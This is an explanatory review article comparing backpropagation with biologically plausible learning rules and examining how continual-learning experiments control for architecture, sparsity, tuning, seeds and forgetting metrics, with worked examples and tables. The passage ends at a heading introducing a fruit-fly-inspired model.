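# Biologically Plausible Learning Rules Compared with Backpropagation in Continual Learning

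## Backpropagation, its biologically plausible rivals and continual learning

Backpropagation is the standard method for training artificial neural networks. It calculates, layer by layer from the output back, how much each weight (the strength of one connection) affects the network's error. Training then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could do this. Over several decades, researchers have therefore proposed biologically plausible learning rules, which change weights using only signals a synapse could access, or at least come closer to this than backpropagation does.

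Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks without access to all the earlier data. Networks trained with backpropagation often suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on earlier tasks collapses after training on a later one. Animals retain earlier learning much better, so a learning rule closer to the brain's might reduce forgetting. Several papers report that it does, but whether the rule itself produced the gain is harder to establish, because brain-inspired models usually differ from their baselines in several other ways.

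### How backpropagation changes a weight

A layer of a network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and passes each result through an activation function φ. A common choice of φ is the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer and one output layer computes

h = φ(W₁x),  y = W₂h.

A loss measures how far the output y is from the target t. Here it is half the squared distance, L = ½‖y − t‖². Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus to this loss, starting at the output:

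δ₂ = y − t
δ₁ = φ′(W₁x) ⊙ W₂ᵀδ₂
ΔW₂ = −η δ₂hᵀ
ΔW₁ = −η δ₁xᵀ

The δ's are error signals, one number per unit. W₂ᵀ is the output matrix with rows and columns swapped, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and η is the learning rate, a small step size. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that a weight changes in proportion to the activity of the sending unit and to the error for which the receiving unit is responsible. Backpropagation computes each unit's error once and reuses it for all the weights leading into that unit, so the whole gradient takes about as much computation as a single forward pass.

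A small network shows what the backward step does. It has one input with value 1, two hidden rectifier units with incoming weights of 0.5 each, and one output unit that receives from them through weights of 2 and −1. Both hidden units have activity 0.5, so the output is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the target is 1, the output error δ₂ is −0.5 and the loss is 0.125. Passing the error back through the output weights gives hidden errors of −1 and 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weights become 0.6 and 0.45, and the output weights become 2.025 and −0.975. These changes raise the output to about 0.776 and reduce the loss to about 0.025.

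The two hidden units had the same input, incoming weight and activity, but their weights moved in opposite directions because one unit was pushing the output up and the other was pulling it down. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which unit was doing which, and the information available at the two incoming connections would not have been enough to solve it.

### Three objections from biology

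In the example, the errors passed back to the hidden units through the weights 2 and −1, which had also carried activity forward. Software can use one matrix for both directions. Synapses, however, generally conduct in one direction, so a brain would need separate feedback synapses and some way to keep their strengths equal to those of forward synapses located elsewhere. In *The brain as a blueprint*, a survey of brain-inspired learning, Etter (2025) treats this "weight transport problem" as a major obstacle, and there is little anatomical evidence for the symmetry this would require.

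Backpropagation's weight updates are also not local. The update to W₁ multiplies x, which is present at the synapse, by δ₁, which depends on the output error and on all the weights and activities in between. The problem worsens with depth, and in a fifty-layer network, updating a synapse near the input requires a number that summarises everything downstream of it.

Timing is another difficulty, because backpropagation has to finish the forward pass before it can compute an error, and the network has to hold on to its activities while the errors travel back. Neural circuits run continuously, with no obvious separate periods for predicting and learning.

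These objections weigh heavily against the exact algorithm but less against approximations to it. Etter describes a variant, sign symmetry, in which the feedback weights share only the sign of the forward weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it has in some cases approached the accuracy of backpropagation. Exact copies of the forward weights are therefore not necessary, at least on ImageNet, but how much of backpropagation a brain could approximate remains an open question.

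### The rival families

The term "biologically plausible" covers rules that have little in common mathematically. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) distinguish mechanisms that compute an approximate or indirect gradient from local plasticity rules such as Hebb's. They place feedback alignment and target propagation in the first group. The distinction matters for continual learning because a rule that follows the gradient closely is unlikely to forget much less than backpropagation does.

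Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together: Δw = ηxy, where x and y are the two activities. It is a local rule in the strictest sense and needs no target. On its own it makes weights grow without limit, since a stronger connection produces more joint activity. Oja's rule adds a decay term that prevents this:

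Δwⱼ = η(y xⱼ − y²wⱼ).

For a single linear unit, this on average brings the weight vector to a length of one and turns it towards the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Finding that direction is useful, but the process uses no error signal. In the example above, Hebb's rule would add 0.05 to both incoming weights, although one of them needed to shrink. Multiplying every change by one broadcast signal, as dopamine might do in a brain, would scale both changes equally, so it could not shrink that weight alone. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, calls Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" as an account of how deep networks could learn. Montanari and colleagues view this family of rules more favourably and point to local rules that perform competitively on various computational problems.

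Feedback alignment keeps the backward pass but replaces W₂ᵀ with a fixed random matrix B, so that δ₁ = φ′(W₁x) ⊙ Bδ₂. If B holds 0.5 and 1 in the example, both incoming weights grow, one of them wrongly, and the output rises only from 0.5 to 0.527. But the output weights are learning too, and the one that started at −1 moves to −0.975, towards the positive sign of its feedback weight. Over many examples, the forward weights tend to align roughly with the random feedback weights, which then begin to carry useful errors. Feedback alignment removes the need for weight transport but does not address the other two objections. The result can also depend heavily on the starting weights, as *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* found on a task of imitating another network. Other rules in this group let the feedback weights learn as well.

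In target propagation, what travels back is a desired activity instead of an error. A feedback function g, which learns to approximately invert the layer above, converts the target for the output into a target for the hidden layer, and each layer then adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to its target. Since g is never a perfect inverse, a later version, difference target propagation, cancels the inverse's own mistakes by setting the hidden target to

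ĥ = h + g(t) − g(y).

In target propagation, if the output is already right, the hidden target equals the current hidden activity and nothing changes. Target propagation uses an inverse where backpropagation uses a transpose, so the two methods distribute changes differently across a network. With a single weight of 2, backpropagation doubles the error it sends back, while an inverse halves it, because a unit with a strong connection has to move only a little to correct the output. *A Theoretical Framework for Target Propagation* (Meulemans, Carzaniga and colleagues, 2020) reports that most biologically plausible algorithms had neither reached backpropagation's performance nor had a strong theoretical basis. Etter describes later variants of difference target propagation whose accuracy on image classification is increasingly close to that of backpropagation on the same architectures.

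Predictive coding started as a theory of perception, in which each area of the cortex predicts the activity of the area below it. As a learning rule, it first lets all the activities in the network settle so as to reduce the mismatches between layers, and only then changes the weights, each according to an error at one end and an activity at the other. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, set out how this relates to backpropagation. Once the network has settled, the errors pass between layers in the same form as in backpropagation, but the activities have moved in the meantime, so the weight changes come out different. Hold the predictions at their forward-pass values and the two become identical. The claim that predictive coding causes less interference rests on that movement of activities. (The name is not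 stable, incidentally. Safa (2024), in *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks*, uses it for a stack of layers that each learn a sparse code, meaning one in which few units are active at a time.)

### Continual learning and how to measure it

Ordinary training shuffles the data so that each batch roughly resembles the whole dataset, but in continual learning the data arrive in sequence. Safa gives a simple example in which a network sees every image of the digit 0, then only images of 1, and so on up to 9. While the network trains on the 1s, the loss contains no term for the 0s. The network can lower the loss by raising the output for "1" whatever the image, or by changing any hidden weight that helps, including weights it needed to recognise a 0, because nothing in the update for W₁ or W₂ protects them.

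The difficulty depends on what information the network receives at test time. Suppose the ten digits arrive as five tasks of two digits each.

| Setting | What the network must do at test time | Is the task known? |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Choose between the two digits of a given pair | Yes |
| Domain-incremental | Give the same kind of answer for every pair, such as "first or second digit of its pair" | No |
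| Class-incremental | Choose among all the digits seen so far | No |

An accuracy figure means very little without its setting, because the settings differ greatly in difficulty. A network that remembers only the last pair of digits will average about 60% in the task-incremental setting, where it can still guess between the two digits in each earlier pair. The same network scores 20% in the class-incremental setting, because it gives every image a label from the last pair.

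Two measures recur. Write aₖⱼ for the accuracy on task j after training on task k, with T tasks in all. Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end:

A = (1/T) Σⱼ aₜⱼ, with t = T.

Forgetting on task j is the accuracy just after learning it minus the accuracy at the end, aⱼⱼ − aₜⱼ, and papers usually average it over all tasks but the last. Forgetting and final accuracy can rank networks differently. A network that learns a task to 95% accuracy and ends at 80% has forgotten 15 points, while one that never exceeds 60% and ends at 58% has forgotten only 2, so the less accurate network scores much better on forgetting. This can distort comparisons of learning rules, since a rule that learns weakly has less accuracy to lose.

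Several standard methods for reducing forgetting work with backpropagation. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each weight was for earlier tasks and adds a penalty to the loss for changing the important ones. The idea comes from neuroscience, where stabilising synapses may protect old memories. Synaptic intelligence also penalises changes to important weights, but it estimates importance during training, from how much each weight's movement contributed to lowering the loss, so it needs no separate calculation when a task ends. Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks, either stored or produced by a generative model, into later training. The loss then includes the earlier tasks again, but this requires memory for the examples or a second model to generate them.

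Safa argues that sparse networks with Hebbian learning have some built-in protection against forgetting. Few units are active for any one input, and a silent unit's connections do not change, so different tasks end up using partly separate sets of weights. The argument is sensible, but sparse activity protects hidden weights under backpropagation too. When a hidden rectifier unit is silent, its activity h is zero, so its outgoing weights do not change, and the slope φ′ is zero, so its incoming weights do not change either. If sparse Hebbian networks forget less, the reason may well be their sparsity rather than Hebb's rule.

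Safa's own demonstration does not separate the two. It compared a one-layer sparse coding network with an ordinary one-layer supervised network on a small set of digit images, in order from 0 to 9, and the sparse network retained clearly more accuracy. However, the networks differed in their activity, objective and learning rule all at once. The comparison also did not really test backpropagation as a method of credit assignment, because a one-layer network has no hidden units to send an error back to.

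### Two aims for one field

Neuroscientists study these rules to find out how the brain learns. For them, a rule succeeds if neurons and synapses behave as it predicts, even if it learns no better than backpropagation. Engineers want better learners, so they count a rule as successful if it forgets less, or uses less energy and memory at the same accuracy, whether or not any neuron works that way. Safa describes the practical goal as small devices that adapt to their user from a live stream of data, without storing a dataset or sending private data to a remote server.

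Backpropagation has no close competitor in raw capability. Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest demonstrated scales have still been reached only by backpropagation and by methods closely derived from gradients or from passing errors between layers. They attribute this partly to hardware, since mainstream chips handle large batches of dense arithmetic well and scattered local updates poorly. Slow training on such chips is therefore weak evidence against a local rule. Forgetting is a known weakness of backpropagation, but whether rival rules are likely to have an advantage there depends on what one thinks the cortex is doing.

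### Does the cortex approximate backpropagation?

O'Reilly says yes, in the strongest terms. The argument begins with engineering: backpropagation is the only learning method known to scale to human-level abilities, so the neocortex very probably uses some form of it. (That shows backpropagation is sufficient for powerful learning. It does not show that evolution had no other option.) O'Reilly then proposes a mechanism. Many ordinary inputs from the cortex drive a prediction in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and a moment later a few very strong inputs from lower cortical areas impose the actual outcome there. The change spreads through the two-way connections of the cortex, and each synapse adjusts by comparing the two moments:

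Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻,

where the plus marks activity during the outcome and the minus activity during the prediction. One cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. No neuron has to carry an error signal, since the error is simply the difference between two states of the same network. The need for separate phases, which was an objection to backpropagation, here becomes part of the theory.

Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested this at single connections in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). In slices of mouse brain, they stimulated the inputs to a neuron at 25 or 50 pulses per second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100, and drove the receiving neuron to a matching low or high level of activity. They repeated the pattern ten times and half an hour later compared the connection's strength with its initial strength.

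| Activity, first half to second half | Strength relative to baseline | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Low to high | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High to low | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| Low throughout | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| High throughout | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

A simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening when activity is high throughout, which did not happen. It also does not easily explain the first two rows, where total activity was the same but the connection changed in opposite directions. The result therefore counts against the Hebbian rule, but it is much less decisive as evidence for backpropagation. The neurons were in the hippocampus, not the neocortex, and the experimenters imposed the change in activity, so the result does not show that an error at a network's output reaches synapses several stages away. A neuron that learned by moving from its present activity towards a higher target would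 plausibly also strengthen its connections in the same condition.

Max and colleagues also think the cortex approximates backpropagation, but by nearly the opposite means. In their model, one population of neurons carries errors and another carries representations. They assign the first to the upper layers of the cortex (layers 2 and 3) and the second to layer 5. Two streams running in opposite directions connect the areas, and learning is continuous, without separate phases. In simulations, networks learned to imitate a randomly initialised network of the same design, a task that gets harder as the number of areas grows. The model performed about as well as backpropagation, while two models that compute errors inside the dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's inputs) did worse when errors had to cross more than two areas.

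That is a strong result for a model with so many biological constraints, but the simulations assume some of what a brain would have to achieve. To save computation, Max and colleagues set the feedback weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights instead of learning them with a local rule. Their error neurons can also send negative signals, which a real neuron's firing rate cannot do directly, and small variations in those neurons disrupted learning. O'Reilly sees no significant evidence for the strict separation of pathways that models with explicit error neurons need.

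The most direct evidence from living animals comes from *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, by Francioni, Tang and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Teaching signals are hard to find because nobody knows what any given neuron ought to be doing, so the experimenters chose the neurons' roles themselves. They connected eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen, so that activity in half of them turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle and activity in the other half turned it away. As the mice learned, the dendrites of the two groups received signals of opposite sign in all six animals. When the experimenters activated inhibitory cells that suppress these dendrites, the signals vanished and the mice failed to learn.

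This is evidence against the idea that the cortex learns only from a single broadcast signal, which would have been the same for both groups. It is not specific evidence for backpropagation, because the signals followed how fast the error was changing rather than the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues note that their data could also fit difference target propagation. The effects were also modest. A decoder using the dendritic signals could tell successful from unsuccessful trials 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

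Other researchers think the evidence already favours target learning, in which feedback pushes a neuron towards a desired activity and the neuron learns to need less pushing next time. *Challenging Backpropagation*, a preprint, compares this hypothesis with backpropagation using recordings from single neurons in mouse cortex and imaging of the lateral visual cortex, and reports a critical discrepancy between cortical learning and standard machine learning. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (2025), a conference abstract, describes the same combination of methods and finds that population activity is closer to target learning. The two are probably best counted as one body of evidence. Max and colleagues accept that recent recordings favour target learning, and respond by strengthening the influence of the error signals in their model,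 which shifts it smoothly from something like backpropagation to something like target learning.

If the cortex computes something close to the gradient that backpropagation computes, a faithful model of it should change its weights in nearly the same way and forget nearly as much. Animals would then have to keep old memories by other means, perhaps replay, stabilised synapses or sparse activity, all of which can be added to a network that learns by backpropagation. There is reason to expect that copying the cortex's learning rule would reduce forgetting by itself only if the cortex learns on some other principle, and even then an update that differs from the gradient might overwrite more old knowledge. Networks in the simulations of Max and colleagues learned well while their weight changes pointed as much as 90 degrees away from those of backpropagation, so even a model built to approximate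 backpropagation can change its weights differently, and the effect on earlier tasks has to be measured.

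## What a fair comparison has to hold equal

To measure how a learning rule affects forgetting, an experimenter would ideally train the same network twice, once with backpropagation and once with the new rule, and compare how well it still performs the earlier tasks. This is difficult with brain-inspired models because they tend to combine a new learning rule with other changes. A model based on the fruit fly's sense of smell, for instance, also has its own wiring and sparse activity. Eight things besides the learning rule often differ in these comparisons.

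| What differs | How it can create a false advantage |
|---|---|
| Architecture | More hidden units, or a separate output layer for each task, leave the tasks more room to avoid one another under any rule |
| Sparsity | Silent units keep their weights under backpropagation as well as under Hebbian learning |
| Input features | Good fixed features leave little to learn, and later tasks cannot overwrite them |
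| Continual learning mechanism | Replay, frozen weights or a penalty on change protects old tasks directly, so a model that has one beats a model that has none |
| Optimiser | Step sizes decide how far each new task moves the weights, and so how much it overwrites |
| Tuning effort | The best of many attempts beats the best of a few, even between equal methods |
| Passes over the data | A short schedule favours rules that learn quickly, while a long one gives the latest task more time to overwrite the others |
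| Compute and memory | Extra steps per example, or a store of old images, can buy accuracy that the baseline could have bought too |

Several of these can enter an experiment meant to be fair. In *Is Bio-Inspired Learning Better than Backprop?*, Gupta, Modi and colleagues (2022) compared backpropagation with five brain-inspired rules on non-sequential classification, using four-layer networks throughout. One test trained the networks for 20 epochs (passes over the data) on a fifth of the training data from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The Hebbian network beat backpropagation by about 20 percentage points in that test.

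To make the comparison fair, Gupta and colleagues left dropout, batch normalisation and other training aids out of every network. But the Hebbian network kept its own image preprocessing, its own pruning of weak connections and a different final layer, a ridge classifier, which can compute its weights directly instead of learning them in small steps. Some of the network's speed may therefore come from that layer. Dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting, and they observed that backpropagation overfitted substantially on the related CIFAR-100 dataset, so leaving dropout out probably did not affect all the networks equally.

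The learning rate for backpropagation was chosen by a search, while the other rules used their inventors' recommended settings on the image tasks. The search gave a rate of 0.00001 for images and 0.001 for a text task, and the image networks used the same rate whether they trained for 20 epochs or 100. A rate that low may work well over 100 epochs but leave a network undertrained after 20. When trained on all the data for 100 epochs, backpropagation matched the best of the other rules on CIFAR-10.

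### Two meanings of "matched"

Papers often describe a baseline as matched when it has the same number of parameters, but networks with nearly equal parameter counts can have very different architectures. A network with 784 inputs, 400 hidden units and 10 outputs has 317,600 weights if every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. A second network with the same inputs and outputs but 2,000 hidden units, each connected to only 149 of the inputs and to all 10 outputs, has 318,000 weights.

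Suppose that half the hidden units in the first network respond to any given image, while competition leaves only 100 active in the second. If the active units were chosen at random, two images would share, on average, 100 of their 200 active units in the first network but only 5 of their 100 in the second. The second network has far fewer weights that both images can change, so it should forget less with either learning rule. A paper that trained the first network by backpropagation and the second by a Hebbian rule could truthfully call the comparison "parameter-matched", but the result would provide almost no evidence about the Hebbian rule itself.

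In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) trained a system with local updates to predict the next byte of text across 15 domains in sequence. They compared it with a parameter-matched Transformer protected against forgetting by an online version of EWC. Their system forgot substantially less, but it also had fixed random codes for pairs of bytes, enforced sparsity and a two-tier memory, none of which the Transformer had.

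The rule for its output weights multiplies the error in the predicted probabilities by the input activity. Backpropagation would compute the same update for a single layer of this kind. Unlike in ordinary training, no error is passed further back, and the byte codes keep their initial values. Atmuri and Bhogarajula acknowledge this and call for further work on the separate roles of rule, representation and architecture.

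Matching the architecture exactly removes this problem but can introduce the opposite one, because an architecture that suits the new rule may suit backpropagation poorly. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compares several backpropagation baselines with a Hebbian network that had non-negative weights, only about a tenth of which remained after pruning. The accuracies below, in per cent, are for VGGSound100, a set of video clips in 100 classes, which the networks learned all together rather than in sequence.

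| Network | One hidden layer | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, sparse, no negative weights | 60.7 | 56.9 |
| Backpropagation, sparse, no negative weights | 56.0 | 2.0 |
| Backpropagation, sparse | 62.8 | 59.1 |
| Backpropagation, dense | 62.8 | 62.7 |

Against the most closely matched baseline, the Hebbian rule wins by almost 5 points in the shallow network and by 55 in the deep one. Against either of the others it loses. The 2% is close to guessing. It shows that backpropagation could not train five layers without negative weights unless it had extra help, such as connections that skip layers, and hardly anyone using backpropagation would impose that restriction. (Accuracy was not the main interest of Inoue and colleagues. They wanted compact representations, and by their measure the Hebbian network was far more economical than sparse backpropagation in the deep case.)

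A paper should report both the matched baseline, as evidence about the rule, and the best baseline, as evidence about whether the whole model is worth using. Ideally it would also test the new rule in the standard architecture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brain-inspired model ends a sequence of tasks at 80% and an ordinary network trained by backpropagation ends at 65%. If backpropagation reaches 79% in the brain-inspired architecture, then 14 of the 15 points came from the architecture and 1 from the rule. If it reaches only 60% there, the rule adds 20 points in that architecture, but the full model still leads the best baseline by 15.

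### Shared inputs and what they hide

A comparison of learning rules needs a shared input representation, because learning from good features is easier than learning from pixels. Inoue and colleagues gave every network the same features, taken from large pretrained models of video and sound, and argued that any differences could then be attributed to the learning rule. That claim is too strong, because the networks also differed in batch size, input scaling, activation functions and learning rate. The Hebbian networks used batches of 1,000 examples, while standard backpropagation used batches of twice the number of classes, or 200 for VGGSound100. Some of these differences are unavoidable even with careful matching, since a learning rate that suits one rule can make another diverge.

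Shared features also remove most of the difficulty from the test. Credit assignment matters because hidden layers have to learn useful features, and here large models trained by other means had already learned them. Inoue and colleagues ran a control that compressed the features with principal component analysis and put the same kind of classifier on top. It reached 67.8% on VGGSound100, more than any network in the table, without any hidden layers trained by the competing rules. When the networks had to start from the raw pixels of handwritten digits, sparse backpropagation reached 96.5% and the Hebbian rule 91.7%, a gap of 4.8 points compared with 2 on the shared features. The wider gap is what one would expect if the fixed features had masked a weakness in the Hebbian rule's ability to learn features, but the datasets differ, so this is only suggestive.

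In continual learning, fixed features also cannot be forgotten, because a model that trains only its last layer never changes the layers below it. Random-feature and class-mean baselines, which train no hidden layer, help show how much of a result the inputs already explain.

### Tuning and luck

Every method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the experimenter chooses before training. Suppose the accuracy of two methods across settings follows the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries 5 settings for the baseline and 50 for its own method, and reports the best result for each. On average, the best of 5 draws from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations (2.3 points) above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 standard deviations (4.5 points) above it. The team's method therefore appears about 2.2 points better on average,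 only because the team tried more settings for it.

Whether the 2.2-point gain would reappear in a repeat run depends on what caused the spread in scores. If it was only luck, rerunning the winning setting would bring the score back to the mean. If some settings really are better, the gain would reappear, but the baseline could have gained as much with 45 more trials.

Poor tuning misled researchers about EWC in particular. Several reports had found that it did badly on Split MNIST, a sequence of five pairs of handwritten digits, even when the network was given the identity of the current pair. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) searched a much wider range of penalty strengths and got 98.6% with values several orders of magnitude larger than usual. EWC needs such large values here because it calculates importance from gradients, and telling two digits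 apart is so easy that the gradients almost vanish by the end of a task. A brain-inspired rule that beats EWC at its usual settings may therefore have beaten a version whose penalty was too weak to have much effect.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials does not make a comparison fair by itself, because a continual learner in use cannot train on its future tasks in advance. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, note that the usual procedure trains on the whole sequence of tasks many times, picks the best settings and then reports results on that same sequence. Many papers also tune on the test data. Cha and Cho instead chose settings on one set of classes, from 30 random combinations with five class orders each, and applied them unchanged to a sequence built from different classes. Over more than 8,000 experiments in the class-incremental setting,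 most leading methods failed to reach their reported performance, and the tendency was strongest among the newest. These were mostly elaborate methods trained with backpropagation, so overtuning is not limited to brain-inspired work, but a new rule with several extra constants of its own is clearly at risk of it.

Luck also enters through the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and often its order of classes. If each method's results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the number of runs per method needed to detect a true gap of Δ is roughly

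n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With a spread of 2 points and a gap of 2 points, n is 15.7, so each method needs about 16 runs. With 5 runs each, the chance of detecting that gap falls to about 30%, and the true gap would have to be about 4 points for the chance to be 80%.

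The number of seeds needed falls quickly as results become more stable, to about 5 if the spread is halved to 1 point. Giving both methods the same class orders and comparing them order by order can also help, since some orders are harder for every method. Van de Ven and Tolias used 20 seeds. Inoue and colleagues used 5 for most results and had a single valid run for one baseline.

### Forgetting has to be read beside accuracy

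Measuring accuracy against chance shows how misleading a weak learner's low forgetting can be. Suppose two networks learn a series of two-way choices, where guessing gives 50%. The first reaches 98% on each task just after learning it and ends at 74%, while the second reaches 60% and ends at 55%. The first has forgotten 24 points and the second only 5, but each has lost half of what it had learned above chance. The second also ends 19 points less accurate than the first, and it might be the same network trained with a lower learning rate.

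Atmuri and Bhogarajula's system forgot less than the Transformer but, as they acknowledge, was far less accurate. On Split MNIST it showed no advantage. Low forgetting can be useful even when accuracy is low, because a system may need to be predictable more than it needs to be accurate. But it is weak evidence that a learning rule protects memories unless a baseline held to the same initial accuracy forgets more.

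In the class-incremental setting, the usual forgetting measure also wrongly counts the drop in chance accuracy as new classes are added. A program that guesses at random among the digits that have appeared so far scores 50% on the first pair after the first task and 10% after the fifth, when there are ten digits to choose from. Averaged over the first four pairs, its measured forgetting is 16 points, even though it never learned anything.

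In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues therefore advise against the usual measure of forgetting in class-incremental tests. They instead use cumulative forgetting, which compares earlier and later accuracy on the same set of classes and ignores the outputs for classes that arrived afterwards. The random guesser would score zero on it. In their experiments, the usual measure showed a large and growing loss, while the cumulative one showed that most methods had improved on old classes as training went on.

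### The corrections to continual learning tests

Around 2018, continual learning researchers began to find that their standard tests had been flattering a whole family of methods. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, set out five conditions for a test:

- Later tasks should resemble earlier ones enough to cause confusion.
- All tasks should share the same outputs.
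- The model should not learn at test time which task it faces.
- It should not retrain freely on old tasks.
- There should be more than two tasks.

The conditions about outputs and task labels matter most in practice, because a task-incremental test doesn't meet them and so can't detect confusion between digits from different pairs. Farquhar and Gal ran Split MNIST both ways. With separate outputs for each pair, every method they tried looked good. With shared outputs, EWC and a related Bayesian method completely forgot the earlier digits, and only a method that replayed generated images stayed nearly perfect.

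Permuted MNIST, a popular test in which each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in a new way, falls short of their condition about resemblance. The new images don't resemble earlier ones, so the network's first predictions are uncertain instead of confidently wrong, which makes the sequence easier. Results from van de Ven and Tolias fit this criticism. In the domain-incremental setting, EWC improved on an unprotected network by 16 points on Permuted MNIST and by only 5 on Split MNIST.

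Van de Ven and Tolias gave the settings their present names. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. All methods used the same basic network and similar training, and for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they also used the same frozen early layers. The table gives the final accuracies of some of these methods in per cent.

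| Method | Split MNIST, task named | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, task named | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 8.1 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| Separate small network per task | 99.6 | not possible | 76.8 | not possible |
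| All data at once | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

EWC's accuracy falls from near the top of the range to the bottom, even though the method is unchanged. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this happens because a penalty can preserve the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but the network is never trained to tell 1 from 2. Replay provides that training by putting both digits in the same batch. Classifiers that store a template for each class and compare inputs with the templates at test time also avoid the problem.

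Both halves of the table matter for judging a new learning rule. When the task is named, dividing the available weights among separate small networks beats EWC and replay on both datasets, and those networks forget nothing. Beating only unprotected backpropagation there is therefore very weak evidence for a new rule. The same is true of beating only EWC in the class-incremental setting, where EWC is barely distinguishable from no protection. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes these settings as widely used and notes that they also extend to data without clear boundaries between tasks.

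### Replay as the baseline to beat

Plain replay of stored images did well in the 2022 comparison, and more complicated methods using the same images often did worse. In 2023, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues tested plain replay in a harder form of the class-incremental setting, where data arrive ten images at a time and the network has only a few training steps on each batch. They gave every method 200 tuning trials on the first 4 of 20 tasks. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, plain replay ended at 28.2%. Six more elaborate replay methods ended between 28.2% and 30.4%, and a reference network that received the data in shuffled order reached only 35.3%. On a second dataset, two of the six did clearly worse than plain replay.

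Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues concluded that basic replay, when properly tuned and implemented, is "a very strong baseline". The tuning can matter more than the choice of method. One of the elaborate methods had drawn 118 old images per step from memory, while plain replay drew 10. With a store of 8,000 images, raising the 10 to 118 lifted plain replay from 34.9% to 43.0% and closed the gap between them. That is a bigger gain than most new methods offered, and it came from one number that a hurried author might never have changed. (It is also extra computation, so a comparison at equal cost might look different.)

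In the same experiments, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues also froze each network's hidden layers after training on the full sequence, then trained a new output layer on all the data. The network with plain replay then reached 44.9%, against 45.8% for the reference network. Its hidden layers had lost almost nothing, and most of the damage was in the output layer. If that holds more widely, a learning rule that assigns credit to hidden layers better would prevent little additional forgetting in a network that already uses replay.

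Whether replay or EWC is the stronger baseline can depend on the network. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared them on CIFAR-100, with replay storing 500, 2,000 or 6,200 images. The largest store took up about as much memory as EWC needs on a small convolutional network to keep an old value and an importance for every weight. On ResNets, a standard type of deep image network, replay beat EWC at every store size. On the small network, trained from scratch, every version of EWC beat replay at every store size, and EWC combined with only 500 stored images also beat replay alone. The experiment used three seeds, too few to settle small differences, but brain-inspired rules mostly run on small networks, so a paper about one should tune and report both baselines. Where privacy rules forbid keeping old data, stored images can't be replayed, so the baseline has to be the best of the remaining methods.

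## The fruit-fly model and its matched baselines

The FlyModel, a classifier based on the fruit fly's sense of smell, was tested with better controls than most brain-inspired models. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha introduced it in a 2021 preprint, *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, and published a revised version, *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning*, in 2023. They gave nearly all their baselines the same layers, widths and input features as the FlyModel, and replaced parts of the model one at a time, so we can estimate how much of its advantage came from the learning rule.

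### The fly's odour circuit

Early stages of the fly's olfactory system filter out noise and adjust for the strength of an odour. Fifty types of neuron then represent the odour by their firing rates. They feed about 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which adds up the rates of roughly six of the fifty types, chosen almost at random. The Kenyon cells all excite a single neuron, which inhibits all of them. Only the 5% with the strongest input, about 100 cells, keep firing, so two different odours usually activate largely different groups of Kenyon cells.

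The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that drive behaviour, such as approaching or avoiding a smell. If the fly gets an electric shock while it smells an odour, another neuron releases dopamine onto the synapses of the "approach" output neuron. The synapses from active Kenyon cells weaken, so the fly avoids the odour the next time it smells it. Synapses from silent Kenyon cells do not change. Synapses onto the "avoid" neuron do not change either, because the dopamine stays within one compartment. The change at each synapse therefore depends on only two signals, the activity of its own Kenyon cell and the local dopamine.

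### The model, step by step

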